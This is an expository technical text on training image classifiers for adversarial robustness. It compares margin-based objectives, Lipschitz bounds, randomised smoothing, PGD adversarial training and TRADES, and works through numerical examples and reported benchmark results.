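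Differentiating through the steps also avoids the zero gradient that a program gets if it treats the finished perturbation as a constant. For example, suppose the gap is x² − θ, with input x = 4 and θ = 4. The true distance is 4 − √θ, and its derivative with respect to θ is −0.25. Differentiating the length of the perturbation gives −0.125 after one DeepFool step, −0.22 after two and −0.249 after three.

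Yan and colleagues add this length to an ordinary classification loss. They first divide it by the length of the image, which gives a relative length r, and then pass r through an exponential function. The added term is

exp(−c·r) for a correctly classified image, and exp(c′·r) for a misclassified one

with positive constants c and c′. Lowering the first expression lengthens the perturbation needed to break a correct answer. Lowering the second shortens the perturbation needed to change a wrong one.

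They chose the exponential because a linear function made it hard to balance robustness and accuracy. Images that were already extremely robust dominated the linear term, so training neglected those with small perturbations, and this could also harm the classification loss. With c = 25, which they used in most of their MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, an image with r = 0.02 has 90 times as much influence per unit of r as one with r = 0.2.

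Yan and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks with this objective:

| Network | Clean accuracy, before → after | Average r under DeepFool, before → after | Accuracy under PGD, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.3% → 98.7% | 0.111 → 0.225 | 1.2% → 33.2% |
| MNIST, convolutional (LeNet) | 99.0% → 99.3% | 0.205 → 0.284 | 26.2% → 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 79.7% → 81.7% | 0.026 → 0.053 | 21.3% → 45.1% |
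| CIFAR-10, network-in-network | 89.6% → 90.0% | 0.042 → 0.056 | 34.4% → 51.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.6% → 69.7% | 0.0016 → 0.0024 | not tested |

Robustness rose in every row without loss of clean accuracy, which is unusual for a robust training method. But the PGD budget on CIFAR-10 was only 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. The average DeepFool perturbation for the first CIFAR-10 network doubled from 0.18 to 0.36 in l2, which is still below the usual l2 limit of 0.5. DeepFool was also used in training. Yan and colleagues tried another minimum-norm attack, Carlini and Wagner's, but as they ran it, it needed longer perturbations on average than DeepFool on both CIFAR-10 networks, so it wasn't a harder test.

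### The estimate can grow while the boundary stays still

Take a classifier with one input u, an example at u = 0, and the gap

g(u) = tanh(k(1 − u))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1 and −1. The gap is zero at u = 1 for every positive k, so the true distance is always 1. At the input, the gap is tanh(k) and its slope has size k/cosh²(k), so the linear estimate is sinh(2k)/(2k). This is 1.81 at k = 1, 6.8 at k = 2 and 33.6 at k = 3.

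The estimate grows because a larger k flattens the curve around the input and concentrates the drop near the boundary. At k = 3, the gap at the input is 0.995 but the slope is only 0.03. A trainer who maximises the estimate can raise k indefinitely without making the example any safer.

The safeguards in the two training methods don't prevent this. With a target of γ = 5, Elsayed and colleagues' hinge loss falls to zero at k ≈ 1.79, though the boundary is still only 1 unit away. Holding the denominator constant reduces the derivative of the estimate with respect to k at k = 3 from 56 to 0.33, which weakens the incentive to raise k but doesn't remove it. DeepFool's later steps don't help either, because they correct estimates that are too short but not ones that are too long. At k = 3, the first step goes from 0 to 33.6, far past the boundary at 1. The predicted class has then changed, so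 the algorithm stops and returns a perturbation of length 33.6.

A network that is flat around its inputs can also show gradient masking, where misleading gradients make gradient-based attacks fail even though misclassified inputs remain nearby. In an image with thousands of pixel values, the tiny gradient in a flat region may point well away from the closest boundary. Good results under FGSM therefore can't rule out an inflated estimate. The amount of inflation in real training has to be measured, but in a 2025 ablation, training on the linear estimate gave almost no accuracy under AutoAttack.

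### Penalising the slope

A related problem affects ordinary training. Once an image is correctly classified, multiplying all the logits by a constant reduces the cross-entropy without moving the boundary. Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, argue that training takes this easy route and so leaves the boundary too close to the data. Their "effective margin" is the linear estimate for l2 perturbations. They don't maximise it directly. They keep the cross-entropy and add a penalty on the slope of every logit at the input:

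cross-entropy + λ Σ_j ‖∇_x z_j(x)‖²

Scaling up the logits now increases the penalty, so the network has to find another way to reduce the loss.

This corrects for scale but not for curvature. In the tanh example, the slope at the input falls from 0.42 at k = 1 to 0.03 at k = 3, while the gap rises from 0.76 to 0.995. Both the penalty and the cross-entropy are therefore lower at the larger k.

On a fully connected MNIST network, the penalty raised accuracy under PGD with an l∞ budget of 0.1 from 24.4% to 87.6%, with a clean accuracy of 97.5%. Adversarial training reached 92.2% to 92.6% at its best settings. On a CIFAR-10 convolutional network with a budget of 0.031, accuracy under PGD was 16.4% with the penalty, at most 4.2% with ordinary training, and about 33% with adversarial training. The penalty lowered clean accuracy on this network from about 82% to 69.8%.

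The MNIST results also show that a larger estimate doesn't guarantee a more robust network. With the penalty, the effective margin on test images averaged 2.24. One adversarially trained network had a smaller average (2.13) but was more accurate under PGD (92.2% against 87.6%). Part of the difference comes from clean accuracy, and the estimate is for l2 distance, while the attack was l∞. With the penalty, the average on training images was 4.41, about twice the test average, whereas ordinary training gave nearly equal averages on both. The penalty may have pushed the boundary away from the training images in particular, or it may only have flattened the network around them.

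Liu and Chan then combined the penalty with adversarial training on a larger CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet. Computing a separate gradient for each class would have been slow, so they penalised the gradient of a weighted average of the logits. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.3% to 52.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.7%. The penalty gained only half a point when added to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training.

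Liu and Chan also tested a method that removes scale by normalising the last layer's features and weights. It added 7.5 points under a 100-step PGD attack but only 1.6 under AutoAttack. Their own penalty added 2.3 points under PGD and 1.9 under AutoAttack, a much smaller drop. They report no AutoAttack results for the penalty without adversarial training.

### Dividing by a slope that nothing exceeds

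Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, reject the gradient at the input as a measure of robustness because it is known to give a false sense of security. They use the Lipschitz constant instead. A network's vector of logits z has Lipschitz constant L if, for every input x and perturbation δ,

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

with both lengths measured in l2. The logit vector can thus move by at most L‖δ‖. The gap shrinks most when that movement is split equally between lowering the true class's logit and raising a rival's, by L‖δ‖/√2 each. The gap then falls by √2·L‖δ‖, so the boundary distance satisfies

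d(x) ≥ g(x) / (√2·L)

The tanh example has a single output, so the √2 drops out. The slope is steepest at the boundary, where it equals k, so the lower bound is tanh(k)/k. This bound falls from 0.76 at k = 1 to 0.33 at k = 3, while the linear estimate rises from 1.81 to 33.6. Training to maximise the bound makes k smaller. As k approaches zero, the curve between the input and the boundary becomes almost straight, and the bound approaches the true distance of 1.

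Lipschitz-margin training builds the bound into the classification loss. Before computing the loss, the program adds √2·c·L to every logit except the true class's, where c is the radius the user wants to guarantee. Suppose a picture of a cat has logits of 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "lorry", and L is 2. The guaranteed radius is 3/(2√2), about 1.06. With c = 0.5, the program adds 1.41 to the wrong logits, and "cat" still leads by 1.59. With c = 2, it adds 5.66, which puts "dog" ahead and makes the loss large. Training can reduce this loss by widening the lead of "cat" or by lowering L. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't put "cat" back ahead, because L grows tenfold too.

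The exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is too hard to compute, so Tsuzuku and colleagues multiply upper bounds for the individual layers. At each training update, they approximate each layer's bound with one step of an iterative method, which takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. At test time, they use more careful calculations so that the guarantee is valid.

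Multiplying layer bounds can greatly overstate the slope. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and the next doubles the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers never stretch a change by more than a factor of 2. In an ordinarily trained MNIST network, Tsuzuku and colleagues' bound on the slope was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. As in the tanh example, training on the loose bound made it tighter. After Lipschitz-margin training, the bound was only 1.42 times the steepest slope they could find.

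The median guaranteed radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. The median perturbation DeepFool used to fool the ordinary network was 0.97, so for more than half of the test images, the trained network provably withstood any l2 perturbation of that length.

The method worked less well on a larger network for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. It raised accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's attack at an l2 length of 0.5 from 21% to 55%, but lowered clean accuracy from 98.3% to 96.4%. The median guaranteed radius was only about 0.03, so most of the robustness in that test was not guaranteed. With a slightly changed architecture and c = 0.1, the median radius rose above 0.08 and clean accuracy dropped to 86%. If c were very large, the best network would give the same answer to every input, because such a network is perfectly smooth.

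### Smoothing with random noise

Randomised smoothing limits the slope without examining the layers. It makes many copies of the input, adds separate Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on them, and returns the most common answer. A single pixel pattern then has little effect on the result, because the result combines the network's answers across a region around the input.

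Write p_A for the probability that a noisy copy gets the true class and p_B for the probability of the most common wrong class. The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability, turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.99 into 2.33. For any underlying network, Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance. The difference between two such values changes by at most 2/σ, and dividing the difference by this slope gives a guaranteed radius:

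R = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, train networks to enlarge this radius. Counting the answers of noisy copies gives no useful gradient, since a small change in the weights usually changes no answer. They therefore average the softmax probabilities of the copies instead, which gives a valid guarantee of its own. The loss has two parts. Every image contributes a cross-entropy term, and every correctly classified image contributes a hinge term:

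λ·max{0, R₀ − R}

where R₀ is a target radius. In the experiments, R₀ was 4σ.

Zhai and colleagues report that maximising R directly leads to exploding gradients. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ is 2.5 at a probability of 0.5, about 38 at 0.99 and about 2,500 at 0.9999, and it has no upper limit. The hinge removes an image from this part of the loss once its radius reaches R₀. Zhai and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that the derivative with respect to the probabilities is always bounded under the hinge, but the bound isn't small. With two classes and R₀ = 4σ, the hinge removes an image at a probability of about 0.99997, where the derivative of Φ⁻¹ is about 7,500.

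A calculation for two classes suggests that the danger comes mostly from rounding. Softmax flattens as a probability approaches 1, which nearly cancels the steepness of Φ⁻¹. For a single noisy copy with ordinary softmax, the derivative of Φ⁻¹(p_A) with respect to the logit gap is 0.63 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.25 at 0.9999. But single-precision arithmetic rounds a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 to exactly 1, where Φ⁻¹ is infinite. The hinge drops images well before their probabilities get that close to 1. Flat crossings of the boundary, which made the gradient of the true distance explode, aren't a problem here because the denominator 2/σ is fixed in advance.

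On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues compared MACER with ordinary training on noisy images and with SmoothAdv, a form of adversarial training for smoothed classifiers. MACER guaranteed correct answers within an l2 radius of 0.5 for 59% of test images, SmoothAdv for 57% and noise alone for 43%. At a radius of 0.75, SmoothAdv led MACER 47% to 43%. Training took 62 hours with MACER, 83 with SmoothAdv and 1.3 with noise alone. MACER took longer than noise alone because it trained for more passes and ran 16 noisy copies of every image. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that MACER can increase the average certified radius by 10% to 20%, but with more than ten times the training computation.

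The average certified radius has the same weakness as the sum of distances in the naive objective. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can make it arbitrarily large. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" is right about every cat, and no perturbation can change its answer. The paper also found that existing training methods that raise the average do so while consistently reducing robustness on hard images, and it reached the best average on CIFAR-10 with strategies such as discarding hard images from training. MACER's hinge could in principle limit the influence of easy images, but its target was set too high. With σ = 0.25 the target radius is 1, and none of the CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison had any test image certified at that radius.

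### The price of a guarantee

For smoothed classifiers, a higher noise level σ allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. MACER's accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images was 81% at σ = 0.25, 66% at σ = 0.5 and 45% at σ = 1. Smoothed classifiers are also slow. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each prediction takes hundreds to thousands of forward passes.

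*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), which reviews ten years of networks with a known Lipschitz constant, points out that such networks need only one pass instead of a search. Ordinary feed-forward networks without attention layers also have a finite constant, but nobody knows its value after training, and Zhang and colleagues call the numerical bounds for standard pre-trained networks vacuous. In much of the recent work, researchers therefore design every layer so that the whole network has a constant of at most 1. This limits what the network can represent, and Zhang and colleagues list lower clean accuracy as a drawback.

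The effect on clean accuracy depends on the task. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), which classifies images by comparing them with learned examples, a Lipschitz loss lowered clean accuracy by 2.66 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.12 points on MNIST. The small three-layer network was already well below the usual CIFAR-10 accuracy without this loss, so the 2.66-point drop may not carry over to stronger networks.

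The trade-off between accuracy and robustness can at least be adjusted. When the Lipschitz constant can't grow, the network can't reduce its loss by scaling up the logits, so the scale set in the loss determines how large a gap between logits training aims for. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses this scale, called the temperature, to choose between accuracy and robustness, with a high temperature favouring accuracy. The method labels every pixel rather than the whole image, and aims for guarantees large enough to be useful while keeping pixel accuracy informative.

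Larger networks have improved both sides of the trade-off. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input and so preserve its l2 length. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so stacking them doesn't loosen the bound. They report the best clean and certified accuracy among such networks on CIFAR-10. They also scaled the design to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, where certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1 improved by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. That radius is still small, because a change of that size spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel photograph alters each colour value by less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

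Zhang and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects an input if its logit gap is too small relative to an estimated slope, since an attacked input can't be far past the boundary. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an l2 budget of 0.5, one version also rejected 93.6% of clean images. When they first trained the network adversarially with PGD, the detector rejected 32.2% of clean images and still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

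## Why does fixing the size of the perturbation help?

Slope formulas avoid the search for the nearest boundary point, but they give either an estimate that can be far too high or a bound that can be far too low. Adversarial training with a fixed budget still uses a search, but the attacker looks for the most damaging perturbation of length at most ε instead of the shortest one that succeeds. The trainer then adjusts the network to reduce the damage.

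### The worst loss within a budget

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, wrote the training problem as

min over θ of Σᵢ max { L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε }

where L is a classification loss such as cross-entropy. If L were 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the sum would count the training examples that an attacker can break within the budget. That count changes only in jumps, so a smooth loss takes its place. The paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method had already discussed this min-max form, mainly for logistic regression, where the maximum has a closed formula.

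Mądry and colleagues adopted the same objective two years later and stressed the guarantee it provides. If the largest cross-entropy within the budget is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the true class has a probability above one half at every allowed perturbation. No allowed perturbation can then change the prediction, so the distance to the boundary must be greater than ε, and this can be established without computing the distance.

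The two papers differ mainly in the attack. Huang and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation at the input and took a single step of length ε. Mądry and colleagues used several steps of PGD. For CIFAR-10 with an l∞ budget of 8/255, their training loop runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and hold the parameters θ fixed.
2. Start each perturbation at a random point within the budget.
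3. Take seven PGD steps with a step size of 2/255.
4. Give each perturbed image its original label and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, treating the perturbation as a constant.
5. Average these gradients over the batch, take one descent step, and discard the perturbations, because the network has changed.

Their larger network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 95.2% and 3.5% for the same design with ordinary training. Later tests mostly confirmed the gain. A network that Ding and colleagues trained at 8/255 kept 46.5% accuracy against repeated PGD runs and perturbations computed on other networks. In a comparison presented in Cevher's *Mathematics of Data* (2023), a network trained with ten-step PGD scored 46.7% against the same attack and 44.4% against APGD, the self-tuning form of PGD that AutoAttack uses. *From Approximation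 to Emergence* (2026) still gives the same objective and attack loop as the basis of adversarial training.

### Differentiating the worst loss

Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, although it depends on θ. Doing so usually gives the correct gradient when the perturbation's size is fixed, but gives a gradient of zero when the objective is the distance to the boundary.

To see why, write φ(θ) for the worst loss at one example and δ* for the perturbation that attains it. Now change the parameters slightly. The limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε doesn't depend on the network, so δ* is still allowed, and the new worst loss is at least the loss at δ*:

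φ(θ + Δθ) ≥ L(θ + Δθ, x + δ*, y)

The two sides are equal when Δθ is zero. If one smooth function never falls below another and they touch at a point, they have the same slope there, since otherwise they would cross. It follows that

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The argument fails for the boundary distance because the old minimal perturbation may no longer reach the boundary after the update.

Danskin's theorem (1966) makes this precise. Cevher's statement of it requires the set of allowed perturbations to be closed and bounded, the loss to be continuous, and the loss's gradient with respect to θ to exist and be continuous in both θ and δ. The worst loss then has a slope in every direction, equal to the loss's largest slope in that direction among the worst perturbations. If there is only one worst perturbation, the formula above gives the full gradient.

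ReLU networks break the smoothness condition. Huang and colleagues' Proposition 3 requires only that the loss be differentiable almost everywhere and that the worst loss change at a bounded rate as θ changes. The formula is then supposed to hold for almost all θ. However, their proof also needs the loss to be differentiable at the worst perturbation, and a maximum can lie exactly on a crease, where the loss isn't differentiable. For example, if the loss is θ − |δ − θ|, the worst perturbation is always δ = θ, which is on the crease. The worst loss is θ, with slope 1, but with δ held constant the slope is 2 on one side and 0 on the other. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will never reach a crease because creases make up a vanishing share of all points, but this argument is convincing only for points chosen at random, which an attack's points are not.

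### Flat crossings and jumps

The gradient of the worst loss doesn't involve dividing by the slope at the boundary, so a slope near zero there can't make it explode. For example, suppose the gap is θ − (u − 1)³, the example is at u = 0 and the budget is 1. The gap is then smallest at u = 1, where it equals θ. Its derivative with respect to θ is always 1, whereas the gradient of the distance to the boundary grows without limit as θ approaches zero.

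A fixed budget also removes the jump in the earlier example, where the gap was

g(u) = (u − 0.5)²(2 − u) + θ

Within a budget of 1, the first term is never negative and is zero at u = 0.5, so the smallest gap is again θ. When θ falls from 0.01 to −0.01, the smallest gap falls by 0.02, and the two-class cross-entropy, ln(1 + e^(−g)), rises from 0.688 to 0.698. The distance to the decision boundary drops from 2.00 to 0.42.

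The example still changes from robust to fragile at this budget, so robust accuracy still jumps, but the dip at u = 0.5 affects the loss before that happens. At θ = 0.01, the classifier is still correct at the dip, but the dip is already the worst point, so a gradient step on the loss raises θ and lifts the dip. The gradient of the distance contains no information about the dip.

The worst loss also has a useful gradient for examples that the network misclassifies, whose distance is stuck at zero.

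### Ties remain

Ties can still occur when the budget is fixed. With the gap 1 − |u + θ| and a budget of 0.5, the smallest gap is 0.5 − |θ|. At θ = 0, u = −0.5 and u = 0.5 both give this smallest gap. Gradient steps of fixed size still move θ back and forth across zero, as they do for the distance.

When several perturbations tie for worst, stepping against the gradient at one of them can raise the worst loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Mądry and colleagues had claimed in their Corollary A.2 that stepping against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero. Cevher gives a counterexample. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a worst perturbation. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so according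 to the corollary, lowering θ should lower the worst loss, but it raises |θ|. The proof of the corollary shows that a step along the gradient raises the worst loss and concludes that the opposite step lowers it, which doesn't follow because both steps can raise the loss at a kink.

Latorre and colleagues propose a method that uses several worst-case perturbations to find a direction that does lower the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training than with PGD, and training was more stable. But ordinary PGD training still gave better results for ReLU networks with batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why. Cevher concludes that the missing guarantee doesn't seem to matter in practice.

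### When the search finds only a local maximum

PGD increases the loss from its starting point and can stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest. Suppose the gap is again (u − 0.5)²(2 − u) + θ, with θ = 0.5 and a budget of 2.2. An attack that starts at the image, u = 0, stops at u = 0.5, where the gap is 0.5, so the example looks safe. But at u = 2.2 the gap is −0.08 and the classifier is wrong. The attack reaches that point only if it starts above u = 1.5, which is 16% of the allowed range.

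The attack's loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value no longer guarantees that the example is robust. The gradient may also be wrong, because it is computed at the perturbation the attack found. An update that makes the network robust to that perturbation may not make it robust to a worse one.

Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. This is correct, but it doesn't cover the rest of the perturbation budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient can be misleading if the attack's solution is far from the best one, and that people usually stop the attack early. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also concedes that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply,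 but says the method seems to give good robustness in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

The best evidence for PGD is an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as random points within the budget, but the losses at these peaks were very similar. Any of these peaks would then give a loss close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't rule out a much higher peak that PGD rarely reaches.

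A poor attack can ruin the training. The larger CIFAR-10 network, when trained on single-step perturbations, had 95.1% accuracy against that attack but 0.0% against PGD.

### Budgets above and below the distance

The distance to the decision boundary differs from image to image, so a single perturbation size is too small for some images and too large for others. Ding and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 describes what an update achieves in each case when the loss is the negative logit gap.

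Let m be the smallest gap within the budget before the update, and suppose that the update raises it. Every point within the budget now has a gap above m, so an attacker has to go farther than before to bring the gap down to m. The update has therefore increased the distance to the level m, and what this means for the decision boundary depends on the sign of m:

- If ε is smaller than the boundary distance, m is positive. The gap passes through m on its way to zero, so the distance to the level m is a lower bound on the boundary distance.
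- If ε is equal to the boundary distance, m is zero, and the update increases the boundary distance itself.
- If ε is larger than the boundary distance, m is negative. The gap passes through zero first, so the distance to the level m is only an upper bound.

An update can raise an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary while the distance itself shrinks. Suppose an example at u = 0 has the gap 2 − u, so its boundary distance is 2. With a budget of 3, the smallest gap is −1. Changing the gap to 0.4(1 − u) flattens the scores, which raises the smallest gap to −0.8 and so reduces the worst loss. The distance to the level −1, which is the upper bound, increases from 3 to 3.5, but the boundary distance falls from 2 to 1.

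The boundary distance can also shrink when it is larger than the budget, but only by a limited amount. With a budget of 1, a gap of 2 − u has a smallest value of 1. Changing the gap to 4(1.5 − u) raises the smallest value to 2 and the lower bound from 1 to 1.25, but reduces the boundary distance from 2 to 1.5. The example is still robust at the training budget because 1.5 is greater than 1.

For cross-entropy, Ding and colleagues extend only the lower-bound case. In that case, the budget must not reach beyond the surface where the true class has a probability of one half. With more than two classes, this surface can lie inside the decision boundary.

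Early in training, most distances are close to zero, so a large budget is above nearly all of them. Ding and colleagues therefore suggested starting with a small budget and increasing it. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with the full l∞ budget from the start, and others with a budget that grew linearly from zero over the first 50 passes through the data:

| Final training budget | Schedule | Clean accuracy | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 | Robust at 24/255 |
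|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | fixed | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| 8/255 | growing | 85.6% | 46.2% | 12.2% | 1.5% |
| 16/255 | fixed | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| 16/255 | growing | 70.7% | 47.0% | 21.7% | 6.5% |
| 24/255 | fixed | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| 24/255 | growing | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% |

With a fixed budget of 24/255, training collapsed to about 10% accuracy, roughly what a network would score by giving the same answer to every image. Such a network's output doesn't change with the image, so attacks can't make it worse. If it gives every class equal probability, its cross-entropy is ln 10, about 2.3, at any budget, which may be lower than the worst-case loss of a network that does distinguish between classes. Mądry and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse in small networks, which learned to answer with one class under PGD training but were accurate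 after ordinary training.

Growing the budget prevented the collapse, as the theorem suggests. It improved clean accuracy and robustness at smaller budgets, but both versions scored 9.7% at 24/255. For final budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, the schedule changed every result by less than two points. The experiment can't distinguish the theorem's explanation from the possibility that a difficult task is simply easier to learn in stages.

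Ding and colleagues also used a minimum-norm attack to estimate how far 500 training images were from the decision boundary during PGD training with an l2 budget of 2.5. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images were still within 0.05 of the boundary, while some were well beyond 2.5. With their own method, which uses a different perturbation length for each image, 20.4% were within 0.05. A fixed budget can therefore leave many difficult images almost unprotected.

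### Charging for distance instead of capping it

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, remove the hard limit and make the attacker pay for distance. With half the squared l2 length as the charge, the loss for one example becomes

φ_γ(θ) = max over δ of [ L(θ, x + δ, y) − (γ/2)·‖δ‖² ]

The penalty weight γ is the same for every example and every network, so the network's parameters again appear only in the loss. Szegedy's attack also traded the perturbation's length against the loss, but it was designed to find a short perturbation for an already trained network.

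A large enough penalty makes the attacker's problem easy. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most K per unit of distance. If γ is greater than K, the penalty curves the attacker's objective downwards more than the loss can curve it upwards, so the objective has only one peak, and gradient ascent finds it quickly. Sinha and colleagues prove that this peak moves by at most a constant divided by γ − K for each unit of change in the parameters. The worst perturbation therefore can't jump, and the gradient of φ_γ also changes at a bounded rate.

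For example, if the loss rises by aδ + δ² along one direction, then K = 2 and the attacker's best choice is δ = a/(γ − 2). With a = 1, the perturbation is 0.5 at γ = 4, 1 at γ = 3 and 2 at γ = 2.5. At γ = 2 the attacker can gain without limit, so no maximum exists. Longer perturbations require a smaller γ, so the guarantee holds only up to some moderate length. The length also depends on the example. At γ = 4, an example with a = 0.1 gets a perturbation of only 0.05, because the attacker gains little by moving it.

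The penalty weight γ corresponds to a limit on the total perturbation across the dataset. If the attacker can divide the perturbation freely among examples, as long as the unweighted penalty averages at most ρ, the average loss can't exceed γρ plus the average of φ_γ. With γ = 4, an average φ_γ of 0.3 and ρ = 0.05, the limit is 0.5. Maximising the penalised loss for each training example gives this certificate for the training data, and Sinha and colleagues add a statistical term to extend it to new data.

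They also prove that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, at the same rate as ordinary training on a non-convex loss. Stopping the attack slightly short of the peak adds a fixed error that doesn't build up. Training takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training, much like PGD training.

The proofs require a smooth network, which rules out ReLU units. Sinha and colleagues recommend smoother units and claim guarantees only for small to moderate robustness.

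### What theory can prove for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, nobody has to search for the worst perturbation. With weights w and an l2 budget ε, the attacker moves straight against the weights and lowers the score by ε‖w‖. If the classifier is right about an example at distance d, its score is ‖w‖d, so the smallest score within the budget is

‖w‖·(d − ε)

When the perturbation size ε is fixed, multiplying the weights by ten, which scales up the logits, lowers the loss of an example only if d is already greater than ε. If d is smaller, the smallest score is negative and a larger scale raises the loss, so training has to move the boundary instead.

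Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) used this formula to study logistic regression in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. They assume that some linear classifier keeps every example at least D from its boundary, and that ε is smaller than D. The worst-case loss then falls roughly as (ln t)²/t after t steps of gradient descent. The number of steps needed to get the boundary at least ε away from every example grows only as a power of 1/(D − ε).

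Ordinary gradient descent can be extremely slow to enlarge the minimum distance. Charles and colleagues give the example of a single positive point at (1, 0), with starting weights (0, c) and no constant term. The largest possible distance is 1. The point's second coordinate is zero, so ordinary training never changes the second weight, and the first weight grows only about as fast as ln t. With c = 5 and a step size of 1, the distance reaches 0.9 after about 30,000 steps. With adversarial training at a budget of 0.9, it takes seven, because the attacker also changes the second coordinate and so makes the second weight costly. (The lower bound in their Theorem 6 is too high. It requires at least e⁵⁰ steps for this case, but the true number still grows faster than any power of 1/(1 − ε).)

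In experiments on artificial data and on measurements of iris flowers, adversarial training quickly increased the distance d to the decision boundary until it equalled the perturbation budget ε. After that, d grew much more slowly. This fits the formula, because once d is greater than ε, training can also reduce the loss by enlarging the weights.

These results depend on taking gradient steps. Charles and colleagues prove that if each round only has to find a classifier that correctly labels all the original and perturbed examples so far, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

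*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, by Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, shows that refitting completely to the latest perturbed examples may never converge. Suppose a feature averages 0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class, and the budget is 0.2 in l∞. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.1 and 0.1, and the refitted classifier gives it a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the averages the other way, to 0.3 and −0.3, and the weight becomes positive again. In an experiment with many such features, the refitted classifiers had perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Minimising the worst-case loss as a function of the weights gives every such feature a weight of zero. Holding the perturbation constant gives the correct slope of that loss only at the current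 weights, so the loop from Mądry and colleagues attacks again after every small step.

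## Which loss should the attack maximise within the fixed budget?

Robust accuracy depends on whether any perturbation within the budget makes the network answer wrongly. The loss that matches this criterion, the 0-1 loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so it changes only in jumps and has no useful gradient.

The attacker and the trainer therefore both need a surrogate loss, and in the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues both use cross-entropy. Cross-entropy suits the trainer because it is high on every misclassified input, so a low value rules out misclassification. But the attacker needs a loss that is highest at a misclassified input whenever the budget contains one, and cross-entropy does not always meet this requirement.

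### Comparing the perturbed output with the clean one

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the robust error, the share of examples that an attacker can make the network get wrong:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of examples that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. For the five inputs with distances 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7 and a budget of ε = 3, the clean error is 20%, the boundary error is 40% and the robust error is 60%.

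Lowering either clean error or boundary error can raise the other. Suppose the inputs lie on a line divided into cells of width ε, with positive and negative labels alternating from cell to cell. A classifier that follows the labels has no clean error, but every input is within ε of a cell's edge, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is lower, at 50%.

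Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own surrogate:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ L(p(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (1/λ)·max { D(p(xᵢ), p(xᵢ + δᵢ)) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε } ]

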